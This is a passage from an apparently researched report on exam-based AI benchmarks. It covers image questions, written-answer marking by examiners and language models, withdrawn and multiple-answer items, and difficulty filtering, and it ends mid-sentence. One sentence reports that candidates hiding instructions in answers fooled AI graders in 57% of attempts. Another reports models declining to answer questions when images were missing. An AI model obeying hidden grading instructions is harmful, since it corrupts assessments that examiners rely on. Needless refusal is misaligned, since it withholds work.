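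Applying the minimums in this way assumes that a model would do as well on the missing questions as on the others. The first session has 80 questions. If the other three sessions are the same length, the full paper has 320, and the mixed papers lack 39 questions for 2022 and 13 for 2023. These are too few to change the result for the strongest models.

The dropped questions could change the result for Lingshu 32B, which passed in 2022 with 62.8%, or about 176 correct answers out of 281. On the full paper of 320 questions it would need 192, so it would have to get 16 of the 39 dropped questions right. This would be hard if many of them were R-type questions, which are much harder to guess. Lingshu also scored exactly 40% on the first 20 questions, the lowest passing score.

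### Comparing different questions

JMed48k allows comparison across professions. Xun and colleagues scored answers to 12,484 questions from 11 Japanese examinations, 2,579 of them with images. The share with images ranges from 4.3% for nurses to 43.7% for dentists. Averaged over the professions, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of the text questions correctly and 78.8% of those with images.

GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on the questions with images, but the images may not account for the whole gap, because those questions may also cover harder topics or require longer reasoning. To measure the effect of the image itself, a researcher has to give the model the same question with and without the image.

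Xun and colleagues removed the images from all 2,579 image questions and left the text unchanged. The table shows average results for the six proprietary models they tested. The last column shows how much accuracy fell without the images.

| Profession | Share with images | Text questions | Image questions | Same questions, image removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 28.5% | 95.2% | 87.5% | 81.8% | 5.7 |
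| Dentist | 43.7% | 85.7% | 57.2% | 49.2% | 8.0 |
| Radiological technologist | 17.2% | 89.8% | 60.6% | 33.3% | 27.3 |
| Pharmacist | 25.0% | 91.4% | 76.5% | 45.0% | 31.6 |
| Nurse | 4.3% | 94.4% | 70.3% | 35.0% | 35.3 |
| Public health nurse | 6.6% | 88.1% | 72.2% | 32.4% | 39.8 |

The results for dentists and public health nurses show why comparing scores on image and text questions is a misleading way to judge how much the images help. In dentistry, the models scored 28.5 points lower on image questions than on text questions, but removing the images lowered their scores by only 8 points. For public health nurses, the gap was smaller, at 15.9 points, but removing the images lowered scores by almost 40.

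The type of image explains much of the difference. Of the 36 image questions for public health nurses, 35 use a chart, graph or table. The text asks about the numbers without giving them, so a model without the image has little information to answer from. Physician questions more often show scans, and their text usually describes the patient's age, symptoms and test results. Across all professions, removing the images lowered the proprietary models' accuracy from 77.3% to 68.1% on questions with scans and from 75.1% to 37.0% on questions with chemical structures.

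This supports describing images in words where possible. Charts and tables are among the images whose absence lowers models' scores most, and they are the easiest to turn into text. Scans are hard to describe without giving away the diagnosis, but leaving them out lowers scores less.

Removing an image may lower a model's score only slightly, either because the text is enough or because the model cannot read the image well. The models scored 81.8% on the physician questions without the images, so the text was usually enough. In dentistry, they scored only 49.2% without the images and 57.2% with them. Most of the dental images are photographs, and the models may not have read them well enough to benefit much. The test measures how much an image helps a model, which can be much less than it would help a dentist.

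The figure for public health nurses is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only 36 questions. Refusals inflate it somewhat as well. When the image was missing, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions across all professions, and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%. Xun and colleagues counted each refusal as an error, but when they told the two models to guess, about a quarter of the answers were correct. Allowing for this, the average loss is still large, falling from 22.9 points to 20.1 for GPT-5 and from 23.1 to 18.1 for GPT-5 mini.

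### Four possible outcomes for each question

An image can mislead a model as well as help it, so an average loss can hide changes in both directions. Xun and colleagues therefore sorted each model's answers into four groups. The table gives GPT-5's results for all image questions, with examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the 2021 physician examination.

| With image | Without image | GPT-5's share | Example from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
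|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 53.2% | Naming the measure on one axis of a standard chart of kidney disease |
| Right | Wrong | 26.6% | Recognising the hormone prolactin from a curve of blood levels |
| Wrong | Right | 3.7% | Choosing a treatment for a vomiting baby |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16.6% | Finding the abnormal part of the heart on a chest scan |

The first two rows add up to GPT-5's accuracy with images, about 80%. The first and third add up to its accuracy without them, about 57%. The images therefore raise its accuracy by a net 22.9 points, the second row minus the third.

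A question about a vomiting baby shows how an image can lead a model to the wrong answer. The girl was 25 days old, gaining weight and otherwise well, and the correct treatment was to lay her on her right side. Gemini chose this when it had only the text, but when it also saw the X-ray study, it diagnosed a twisted bowel and recommended emergency surgery.

For some models, the gains and losses from removing images almost cancel out. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, got 8.3% of the questions right only with the image and 8.0% right only without it. Removing the images lowered its accuracy by just 0.3 points, but changed whether its answer was right on 16.3% of the questions. Either the model read the images and they misled it about as often as they helped, or it got nothing useful from them and its guesses shifted because the input changed.

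To find out which, Xun and colleagues looked at 185 multiple-choice questions whose answer options are images. A model that cannot read the images can only guess, and guessing gives an accuracy of 20.4%. The proprietary models averaged 58.6% and the general open models 43.8%, but the eight medical models averaged 19.8%. Five of those eight, including Hulu-Med 4B, scored at or below the level of guessing. For these five, the second explanation is much more likely. The average is weaker evidence about the other three, which scored above the level of guessing.

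One result from the same set of questions conflicts with the rest. Every model reportedly scored below 10%, worse than guessing, on 52 pharmacy questions with chemical structures as options. That would mean Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 47 of them wrong, but it answered 93.0% of all 430 pharmacist questions with images correctly, making only about 30 errors. The most likely reason is a scoring fault in the smaller test, so its result is poor evidence that models cannot read chemical structures.

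### When a text-only score misleads

If a researcher knows a model's accuracy on both kinds of question, the error from dropping the images is easy to calculate:

overstatement = share of questions with images × (text accuracy − image accuracy)

In dentistry, GPT-5 scored 92.9% on 992 text questions and 69.3% on 771 questions with images. Together, that is about 1,456 correct answers out of 1,763, or 82.6%. Dropping the questions with images therefore raises the score by 10.3 points, which is their share of all questions (0.437) multiplied by the 23.6-point gap between the two scores.

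On the nursing exam, GPT-5's accuracy was 17.8 points lower on image questions than on text questions, but there are so few image questions that dropping them raises its score by only 0.8 points. The physician exam has a much larger share of image questions, 28.5%, but GPT-5 did almost as well on them as on text questions, so dropping them raises its score by 1.6 points. The text-only score is a good substitute for the full score on both exams.

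In dentistry, dropping the image questions can change whether a model passes. The median official pass mark is 65%, which GPT-5 would reach even with the image questions included. Five other models would pass only if those questions were dropped: Grok 4.20, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5 VL 27B and GLM-4.6V. Each scored above 72% on the text questions but below 65% when the image questions were counted too.

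Dropping questions with images can also change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the dental text questions, by 83.6% to 81.5%, but Gemini was ahead on the full set, by 69.5% to 68.3%. Across all professions, Claude and GPT-5 had similar accuracy on image questions when neither was given the images, at 54.7% and 56.8%. With the images, GPT-5 was 20 percentage points ahead. Adding more text questions to a benchmark without images would not reveal this difference.

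Dropping questions with images can hide much weaker performance on them, even when it raises the overall score only slightly. On the exam for radiological technologists, who take X-rays and other scans, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the text questions and 68.4% on the questions with images. Its score on the full set was about 92%, which, like its text-only score, is far above the pass mark of 60%.

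## What changes when written answers are left out?

Dropping the questions with images shortens a paper. Leaving out written answers can remove a whole stage of the examination, usually a later one.

### Passing one stage of several

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that KMMLU-Pro leaves out the later, written stages of Korean examinations, so a model that "passes" a licence there may have passed only the first stage.

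Leaving out written answers makes passes less certain than failures. When candidates must pass each stage separately, those who fail the first cannot make up for it with good written answers, but those who pass it can still fail a later stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 12 passes are therefore the most licences it could have earned if the written stages had been included. The Korean bar examination is an exception because good essays can make up for a weak multiple-choice score.

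### The two phases of the Brazilian bar examination

Law graduates in Brazil must pass an examination set for the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB). It takes place three times a year, and each edition attracts more than 100,000 candidates, of whom 20% to 45% pass. The first phase has 80 multiple-choice questions. In the second, candidates choose one of seven areas of law, draft a legal document worth 5 points and answer four questions worth 1.25 points each. They need 6 of the 10 points to pass.

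Benchmarks often use only the first phase of the exam. The "OAB" benchmark in *Sabiá-2* (2024), a report on a family of Portuguese language models, consists of the first phase of two editions. In *LegalScore* (2025), Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues tested 14 models on objective questions from ten editions and left the written questions for a later part of their project.

*Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) covers the written half of the exam. Its benchmark, OAB-Bench, has 105 written questions from three editions, which make up 21 papers across the seven areas of law. In the drafting task, a candidate must first work out, without a list of options, which document the case requires, such as an appeal or a contract.

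The official marking tables divide the credit for an answer into small parts. In a criminal law question about a convicted man who has died, the first part is worth 0.65 points: 0.35 for stating that death ends the punishment, 0.20 for the legal principle behind this and 0.10 for citing a correct source. A multiple-choice question on the same point would give full credit for the conclusion alone.

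OpenAI's o1 marked the models' answers, using the official tables and commented solutions. The last column of the table shows how many papers each model would pass if all its scores were 1.4 points lower.

| Model | Average out of 10 | Papers passed out of 21 | Passes with 1.4 points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.93 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 6.87 | 18 | 9 |
| Sabiá-3 | 6.55 | 16 | 3 |
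| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.21 | 5 | 0 |

The deduction comes from the team's check of o1's marking. They gave it three scripts by human candidates, all of whom had passed. It gave 9.80 to a script with an official mark of 10.00, matched the official mark of 8.15 on another, and gave 7.50 to one that the examiners had marked 6.10. The exact match was partly luck, because o1 gave 0.4 points too many for the legal document and 0.6 too few for the last question.

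One script is not enough to show that o1 always grades borderline answers this generously, and the team had no failed scripts to test it on. The table does show how much the number of passes depends on the grader. Claude would still lead after the deduction, but Sabiá-3 would lose most of its passes. The models also had no length limit, whereas human candidates get 150 lines for the document and 30 for each question.

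GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sabiá-3 took part in both Brazilian studies, but neither team combined the two phases into one verdict.

### Models and students on the same Thai essays

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* used human examiners instead. The Thai bar examination has no multiple-choice stage. It consists of four sessions with ten essay questions each, and a candidate needs roughly half the marks in a session to pass. The study used a mock paper with three questions on civil and commercial law, each worth 10 points.

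Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and official answers before anyone took the test, so no model could have seen them. The 42 human participants, law students and practitioners preparing for the examination, wrote by hand for up to three hours. The team copied eight models' answers into the same kind of booklet. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from a model.

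| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Human average | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

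The conventional pass mark for three questions is 15. Three of the eight models reached it, as did 15 of the 42 human participants, so the two pass rates were almost the same. (The study's text counts two passing models and puts five at or below the human median of 11.5. Its own scores show three passes and four models below the median.)

The models' scores differed most on the first question, which depended on the difference between the rules for managing a partnership internally and the rules on what partners owe to outsiders. Models that cited only one set of rules lost most of the marks.

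The official marking rule also explains some of the very low scores. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point and a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4, whereas a multiple-choice test would score the correct conclusion higher.

### A disagreement worth six points

All three examiners then marked the same 15 answers independently. Their marks were close on 12. The other three, all answers to the second question, reached the correct result without citing the decisive provision, an exception protecting outsiders who act in good faith. The regulation does not specify how to mark this omission. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. A six-point difference on one question would lower a total of 20 to 14, changing a pass to a fail.

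The study also had 26 language models mark the 15 answers, using the same regulation and official answers. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the three examiners and 0.77 among the three models studied most closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models, so nearly all of the gap came from one unsettled point in the marking rules.

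On that point, 22 of the 26 models marked roughly as the two generous examiners did, and none consistently matched the strict one. The models mostly share one reading of the regulation, so their higher agreement is not evidence that they mark more accurately. A benchmark that relies on them would miss a strict reading that a real candidate might face. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

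Some models had obvious faults as graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points.

### Low marks on the Japanese bar examination

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) reports much lower marks. Three models answered 21 written questions from the 2021 to 2023 examinations, one per year in each of seven compulsory subjects. Each model answered every question under three kinds of instructions, for 189 answers in total. Seven law experts from a Japanese university each marked one subject.

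| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and relevant statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The average was 25.6 out of 100. In the real examination, a score below 25% means immediate failure. GPT-4o averaged well below 25% under every set of instructions. Claude 3 Opus did best when given the statutes, averaging above 25 in six subjects but only 14.7 in civil law. No model averaged more than 18.3 in civil law under any instructions.

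When models were given only the question, they often wrote in fragments and bullet points instead of continuous argument. The experts raised this in 10 of the 36 such answers they commented on, but in only 2 of 32 when the model had seen sample answers. Weak application of the law to the facts declined less, from 36% of the comments on answers written without samples to 28% when the model had both samples and statutes.

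A law graduate also checked every statute and precedent the models mentioned. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 (15%) were false, either because they matched no real statute or because the model misstated the statute's content. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (67%) were false.

o3 had the highest average when it saw only the question, but 35% of its citations were false, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It also cited far more, with 681 mentions against 103. Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal this fault, because the model's score depends only on the option it chooses.

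These marks are hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues could not fully reproduce the official marking, and they warn against comparing the scores with those of real candidates. One expert marked each subject, so the poor results in civil law may partly reflect a strict marker. Low marks can also be normal on such papers, since the human participants in the Thai study averaged only 40%.

Raw percentages mean little when compared across examinations. GPT-4o averaged 69% on the Brazilian papers and about 17% on the Japanese ones, but the law, the questions and the marking all differed. In Brazil, a language model awarded points from a detailed table, while the Japanese experts judged each answer as a whole.

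### How much one human grader can be trusted

Grading problems like these long predate language models. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a marking guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, which means that roughly 58% of the variation in marks came from real differences between the essays. The average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96.

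A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, two graders reach a reliability of 0.73, three reach 0.81 and 17 reach 0.96, as the professors did. The second grader adds more than any later one, so researchers who use a single grader for each answer, as both the Thai and the Japanese teams did for their main scores, miss the largest gain that adding one grader can bring.

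The survey includes other evidence that graders disagree about written answers. In Germany, 15 or 16 people each marked 15 scripts from a mock law examination on an 18-point scale. They had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points, and the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another German mock examination, a detailed scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94, though graders can still interpret the same criterion differently.

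### Language models as graders

Automated graders also do better with a marking scheme written for each question, which Nagl calls the most effective way to increase agreement with human graders. On four American law school examinations, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without the professor's scheme and at 0.78 to 0.93 with it. On a German public law paper, GPT-5's agreement with the instructor rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it received both a sample solution and a marking scheme, though this result is based on 16 scripts. GPT-5.1 agreed less with the human graders when it received the same materials.

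A grader whose marks correlate highly with an examiner's can still be wrong about who passes. Nagl points out that the marks can correlate perfectly and still all be three points too high. The order of the candidates would be right, but some who failed would appear to have passed.

In a Polish study in the survey, a language model wrote three judgments for the examination to join the country's public procurement appeals board. A language model given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90 out of 100, while the examination committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Candidates can also exploit automated graders by hiding instructions in their answers. In tests of graders that used marking schemes, this worked in 57% of attempts on average.

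Nagl concludes that current evidence supports using automated graders for practice feedback, for benchmarks and as assistants to an examiner, but not as replacements for examiners where a grade counts. This is reasonable for benchmarks that rank models. A benchmark that reports a pass needs stronger evidence, because the result depends on how severely the grader marks near the pass mark. Few studies check this. Pires and colleagues did, and found the largest error on the script closest to the pass mark. The same doubt applies to the CFA written answers that o4-mini marked.

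Written questions from the Korean bar examination are already available to benchmark builders. Nagl lists KCL-Essay, in which the correlation between an automated grader's marks and a lawyer's was about 0.8, or 0.7 on hard questions. A language model wrote the grader's marking criteria from expert solutions, and lawyers reviewed only 27% of the criteria.

### What each format measures

Leaving out written answers makes marking cheaper and more consistent. A program can compare thousands of multiple-choice answers with the key at almost no cost, and two researchers marking the same answers will get the same score. Marking one model's written answers on OAB-Bench cost $50 to $55, even without human graders. Good marking schemes also take time to prepare. For one Chinese legal benchmark, experts spent about three hours on each item.

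The price of this convenience is that a model can score without knowing the answer. If it knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) / m

On multiple-choice questions with five options, a model that scores 60% may know only half of the answers, because it would guess a fifth of the others correctly. The correct answer is also among the options, so a model can find it by ruling out four weak choices, even if it couldn't have produced the answer itself. It also never has to notice a legal issue that the question does not mention.

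Early comparisons suggested that models were much better at multiple-choice questions than at written answers. GPT-4's percentile on the US bar examination was far lower for the written part than for multiple choice. In an experiment that Nagl cites, law students who had help from GPT-4 improved by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve on essays.

The gap between written and multiple-choice scores is probably closing for the strongest models. On the third level of the CFA examinations, GPT-4 scored about eight points lower in writing than on multiple choice, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored almost 12 points higher, although a language model marked the answers. The Thai results are better evidence, because examiners marked the answers without knowing who wrote them, and the two best models came within a point of the best human. But that study had no multiple-choice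 part, so it cannot measure the gap directly. Five of its eight models failed, and two of them scored zero on the partnership question, so there is also little reason to infer a written pass from a multiple-choice one.

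## What should be done with ambiguous, withdrawn and multiple-answer questions?

A program can easily mark a multiple-choice paper if every question has exactly one correct option. But examiners intend some questions to have two or more, and they sometimes discover after the examination that a question has several correct options or none.

### Four kinds of problem item

Some items have several correct options by design. The instructions for Japan's 2025 physician examination (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2025) include a sample item in which candidates must choose the two events that require a correction to the official register of physicians. The correct options are a change of name and a change in the prefecture of family registration.

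In other cases the examiners intend one correct answer but later accept more. The health ministry did this with question 28 in section E of the same physician examination, as it announced in *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025). It did the same for two questions in the 110th pharmacist examination, explaining in *第110回薬剤師国家試験の採点にあたって考慮した問題について* that each had several correct answers. The physician ruling came out with the results, five weeks after the examination. A benchmark builder who used an unofficial answer key published before then could mark a correct answer wrong.

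Examiners can also withdraw a question, which usually means giving every candidate the point. Japan's health ministry did so for a question in the 104th pharmacist examination because none of the options was correct, according to *第104回薬剤師国家試験の採点にあたって考慮した問題について*. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice (法務省) did the same for a criminal law question in the bar examination. An amendment had taken effect three days before the examination, but the question relied on the earlier law, and nobody had told the candidates which version to use.

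The fourth kind is an item that was sound in the examination but damaged in copying. A table may go missing, or "m²" may become "m2". The builder can repair such an item from the official paper. Xun and colleagues made more than 26,700 corrections to the full JMed48k collection of 48,862 questions. About 92% of the corrections only standardised file names and option labels, but 55 corrected the recorded answers.

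A misprint in the official exam paper is not always a reason to remove a question. Two general-knowledge questions in Japan's 2025 preliminary bar examination contained misprints, but the Ministry of Justice marked them as usual because the errors did not affect the answers.

### Marking items with several correct options

KokushiMD-10 and JMed48k both use exact matching for questions with several correct options. A model gets the point only if it chooses all the correct options and no others, as in the Japanese physician examination. This rule affects 22% of the scored questions in JMed48k (2,716 of 12,484).

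Multiple-answer questions are harder to guess correctly. Five options form ten possible pairs, so a random guess at a "choose two" item succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary item. *KorMedMCQA-V* leaves out R-type items to keep its evaluation consistent. These are even harder to guess, since an item that asks for three of ten options has 120 possible combinations.

Multiple-answer questions can also be scored with partial credit. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial work, compares exact matching with a rule that gives half credit for an incomplete set of correct options. Every model scored clearly higher with half credit, which suggests that the models more often missed a correct option than chose a wrong one.

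Partial credit can also reward a complete answer more than several incomplete ones. Under a convex rule, each further correct part of a question earns more than the one before. For example, a question with four true-or-false parts might earn 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point for one, two, three and four correct parts. Suppose two models each answer four such questions and get four of the 16 parts wrong. If one model makes all four mistakes in the same question, it scores 3 points. If the other makes one mistake in each question, it scores 2.

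| Where the mistakes fall | Share of parts correct | Score under the convex rule | Score under exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each question | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| All four in one question | 75% | 75% | 75% |

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applies Vietnam's official convex rule to 632 items from 21 school examinations. Compared with plain accuracy, the rule lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by an average of 0.042 points per question, enough to drop the model 13 percentile places on the 2025 history examination. The weakest model lost 0.159 points per question because its mistakes were spread over more questions.

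A researcher who wants to report a pass should use the examination's own scoring rule. Half credit may describe a model's knowledge better than exact matching, but it makes the Japanese physician examination easier than it was for the human candidates.

The scoring of items with several answers also depends more on the format of a model's response. The scoring program for JMed48k accepts a list of options or options joined by arrows, but it does not separate the options in a sentence such as "2 and 4 are correct". If the program cannot read a response, Xun and colleagues count it as an error. To make this less likely, they require models to answer in a fixed data format.

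### What the benchmarks keep and discard

Hong and colleagues removed from KMMLU-Pro all questions that allowed more than one answer, saying that these usually did so because they were ambiguous. This suits their prompt, which asks for a single letter.

JMed48k keeps 95 questions for which the health ministry recognised alternative answers, and a model can earn the point with any of them. The alternatives are single options for some questions, such as 1 or 4, and complete sets for others, such as options 2 and 4 or options 3 and 4. When the alternatives are those two sets, a model that chooses only option 4 gets no point.

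Xun and colleagues excluded another 93 questions from scoring. The ministry had withdrawn some of these and had accepted several answers to others without settling on a definite key. The published answers to the rest were unresolved, for instance because official corrections conflicted. Liu and colleagues also left a small number of blank or invalid questions out of KokushiMD-10.

A withdrawn question can be scored wrongly even when the official key is available. In the key for Japan's 2025 judicial scrivener examination, the Ministry of Justice printed a dash for question 33 of the afternoon paper and noted that everyone would get the point. A program that compared models' answers with the dash would mark every model wrong.

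### One paper under six treatments

For example, suppose an invented exam paper has 20 questions and a pass mark of 60%. It contains far more problematic questions than a real paper would, so that their effects are easy to see.

| Kind of item | Number | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 9 correct |
| "Choose two" | 3 | Only one of the two correct options chosen each time |
| Second answer accepted later | 1 | Matches the newly accepted answer |
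| Withdrawn, with credit for everyone | 1 | Does not match the original key |
| Table lost in copying | 1 | Correct only if the table is restored |

The model's answers to the 19 undamaged items stay the same throughout, but its result depends on how the builder treats the problem items.

| Treatment | Correct | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official marking, table restored | 12 of 20 | 60.0% | Pass |
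| Original key, table still missing | 9 of 20 | 45.0% | Fail |
| Official marking, withdrawn item dropped | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Fail |
| Official marking, "choose two" items dropped | 12 of 17 | 70.6% | Pass |
| All multiple-answer and withdrawn items dropped | 10 of 15 | 66.7% | Pass |
| Official marking, with half credit on "choose two" items | 13.5 of 20 | 67.5% | Pass |

JMed48k drops only the withdrawn item, and the model fails under that treatment. KokushiMD-10 would give the same result if its key included the newly accepted answer. With only the original answer in the key, the score would fall to 10 out of 19, or 52.6%. KMMLU-Pro comes closest to dropping all the multiple-answer and withdrawn items, which raises the score because the model did badly on the "choose two" items. KorMedMCQA-V removes R-type items, which is similar to dropping only the "choose two" items.

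### When everyone gets the point

Dropping an item that the examiners credited to everyone lowers a model's score unless the model got all the other items right. If a paper has n items and the model answers c of the other n − 1 correctly, the two scores are:

with the credit = (c + 1) / n

with the item dropped = c / (n − 1)

In the invented paper these are 12/20 and 11/19, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The effect is smaller in a full-length examination. If two of 200 items are credited to everyone, a model that answers 60% of the other 198 correctly scores 60.4% overall. JMed48k excludes fewer than two questions per examination on average, so this choice probably affects few of its verdicts.

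Some rulings cannot be reproduced if every candidate is scored on the same number of items. In the 107th nurse examination, the health ministry counted one question for candidates who had answered it correctly and left it out for those who had not. It explained in *第107回看護師国家試験における採点除外等の扱いをした問題について* that the question was suitable in itself but did not belong among the required questions. If two candidates each answered 11 of the other 19 items on a 20-item paper correctly, the one who also got the disputed item right would score 12 out of 20, and the other would score 11 out of 19.

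Crediting everyone has a different effect under relative grading. If two candidates are tied on all the other items but only one gave the answer the examiners originally wanted, the credit removes that candidate's lead. Korean bar candidates made this objection in 2021, after the justice ministry gave everyone full marks for a question at the centre of a "copy-paste" controversy. Kim (2021) reports in *10th Bar Exam Constitutional Complaint Petition* that they argued this was no different from giving everyone zero and would disadvantage more than 1,500 people.

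Giving every candidate credit for a question does not change the ranking, because it adds the same number of points to every total. Under absolute grading, however, the credit can lift a candidate above the pass mark. When a researcher compares a model with that year's cut-off, the model should get the same points, because the candidates' totals include them.

### Errors in the older KMMLU

The errors that Hong and colleagues found in 7.66% of the older KMMLU's test questions fall into four types.

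| Error type | Questions | Share | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor clarity | 1,284 | 3.67% | Unclear or ungrammatical text, such as a space after every syllable |
| Notation error | 846 | 2.42% | Mistakes in mathematical or chemical expressions |
| Ill-posed question | 512 | 1.46% | No table, formula, image or other information needed for the answer |
| Leaked answer | 42 | 0.1% | The correct answer appears in the question itself |

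They found the leaked answers by searching for text shared by the question and its answer, and used GPT-4o to find the other errors. The counts are estimates, since GPT-4o could have missed faulty questions or flagged sound ones.

Models scored higher on questions with leaked answers than on sound ones, because they only had to copy the answer. They scored lower on the other three types. An ill-posed question lacks figures needed to solve it, so a model may have to guess even if it can solve sound questions on the same subject.

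Too few questions have leaked answers to change the overall score much. For a model that answers 60% of sound questions correctly, getting every leaked question right would raise the overall score by only about 0.05 percentage points, while guessing among four options on the ill-posed questions would lower it by about 0.5 points.

The difference in scores between faulty and sound questions does not measure the effect of the faults exactly, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Notation errors, for example, can occur only in questions that contain formulas or units. Testing models on the same questions before and after repair would separate the effect of the faults from that of difficulty.

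The older benchmark also contained repeated questions, about 5.36% of its test set, which give extra weight to the knowledge they test.

### Filtering by difficulty

Hong and colleagues also produced KMMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the old benchmark. It has 2,587 questions from the examinations for 100 technical qualifications, such as quality management engineer. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or at least nine years of experience.

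Besides removing errors and duplicates, the team removed easy questions. It gave each question to seven small models and discarded it if at least four answered correctly, which removed 38.6% of the questions. If all seven models had guessed independently among four options, at least four would have been right on about 7% of the questions, so luck explains only a small part of the removals.

Removing easy questions widens the score gaps between the stronger models. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. A filter removes 39 easy questions that both models got right.

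| Model | All 100 questions | Remaining 61 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| B | 70.0% | 50.8% |

The gap between the models grows from 10 points to more than 16, which makes them easier to tell apart. But the original pass mark no longer applies, because the examiners set it for a paper that included the easy questions, and a candidate who barely passes may need the marks from those questions. With a pass mark of 60%, model B passes the full paper and fails the filtered one, although the model has not changed.

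Filtering also biases scores downward for the models used as filters, because a question is kept only if most of them got it wrong. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.59% on KMMLU-Redux, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The bias can reverse comparisons between models. Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the models used to filter questions, scored 33.27% on KMMLU-Pro, ahead of the newer Qwen3-1.7B at 30.42%. On KMMLU-Redux it scored 24.74%, behind Qwen3-1.7B at 28.99%. The benchmarks cover different subjects, so the filter may not explain the whole reversal, but Hong and colleagues mark the filter models' scores as biased. They list eight filter models, although the text gives the number as seven. The extra one is probably Ko-R1-7B, whose score is not marked as biased.

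Larger models from the same families may share some of the filters' mistakes, which would make the questions slightly harder for them than for their competitors. Two of the filters were EXAONE models from LG AI Research, so this could lower the scores of the developer's newer models.

The ranking of models barely changed between KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux. Hong and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means that the order is identical. For n models without ties, the formula is:

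rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

With 30 models, for example, a correlation of 0.995 would allow about eleven pairs of models next to each other in the ranking to swap places. The result supports using the much smaller benchmark to rank models, but it does not show that difficulty filtering alone preserves the ranking, because the team also changed the selection of examinations and removed errors. A high correlation is also easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, so the order of the best few could still be uncertain.

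### Should a benchmark discard ambiguous items?

There are good reasons to discard an ambiguous item if the aim is to rank models. Experts could not agree on a single answer, so a model's choice of one option over another is weak evidence of its knowledge. Accepting two of five options also raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 40%. A benchmark is simpler to score when every item has one answer.

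For a pass or fail verdict, it is better to keep the item and accept every answer that the examiners accepted. The human candidates' results included it, and the official ruling removes most of the difficulty in marking it. Discarding the item can change a verdict when a subject has few questions. A model with 8 correct answers out of 20 just meets a 40% subject minimum. If the builder discards one of those eight items, the model scores 7 out of 19, or 36.8%, and fails.

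A model's answer to a withdrawn question carries little or no information, so a researcher ranking models can leave these questions out. A researcher applying the official pass mark should instead give the model whatever credit the candidates received. Benchmark builders should repair damaged questions and put them back. Dropping one is reasonable only if the builder cannot recover the missing content or, as with some images, cannot show it to the model.

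In every case, readers need to know how many questions the builder removed from each subject and why. KMMLU-Pro doesn't give these counts, which makes a failure like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in accountancy harder to interpret. Readers also need the date of the answer key, including any later rulings, and the scoring rule for questions with several answers. If the builder filtered by difficulty, the results should be published with the names of the filter models. Publishing the original question numbers lets other researchers reconstruct the full exam. Xun and colleagues go further and keep the 93 excluded questions in the released data, with the answers left blank.

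## How certain is a pass or fail verdict?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 80 of the 150 questions on the Korean lawyers' examination without thinking, which is below the substitute pass mark of 82, and 84 with thinking, which is above it.

### The error on 150 items

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. For an accuracy p on n items that count equally, it is:

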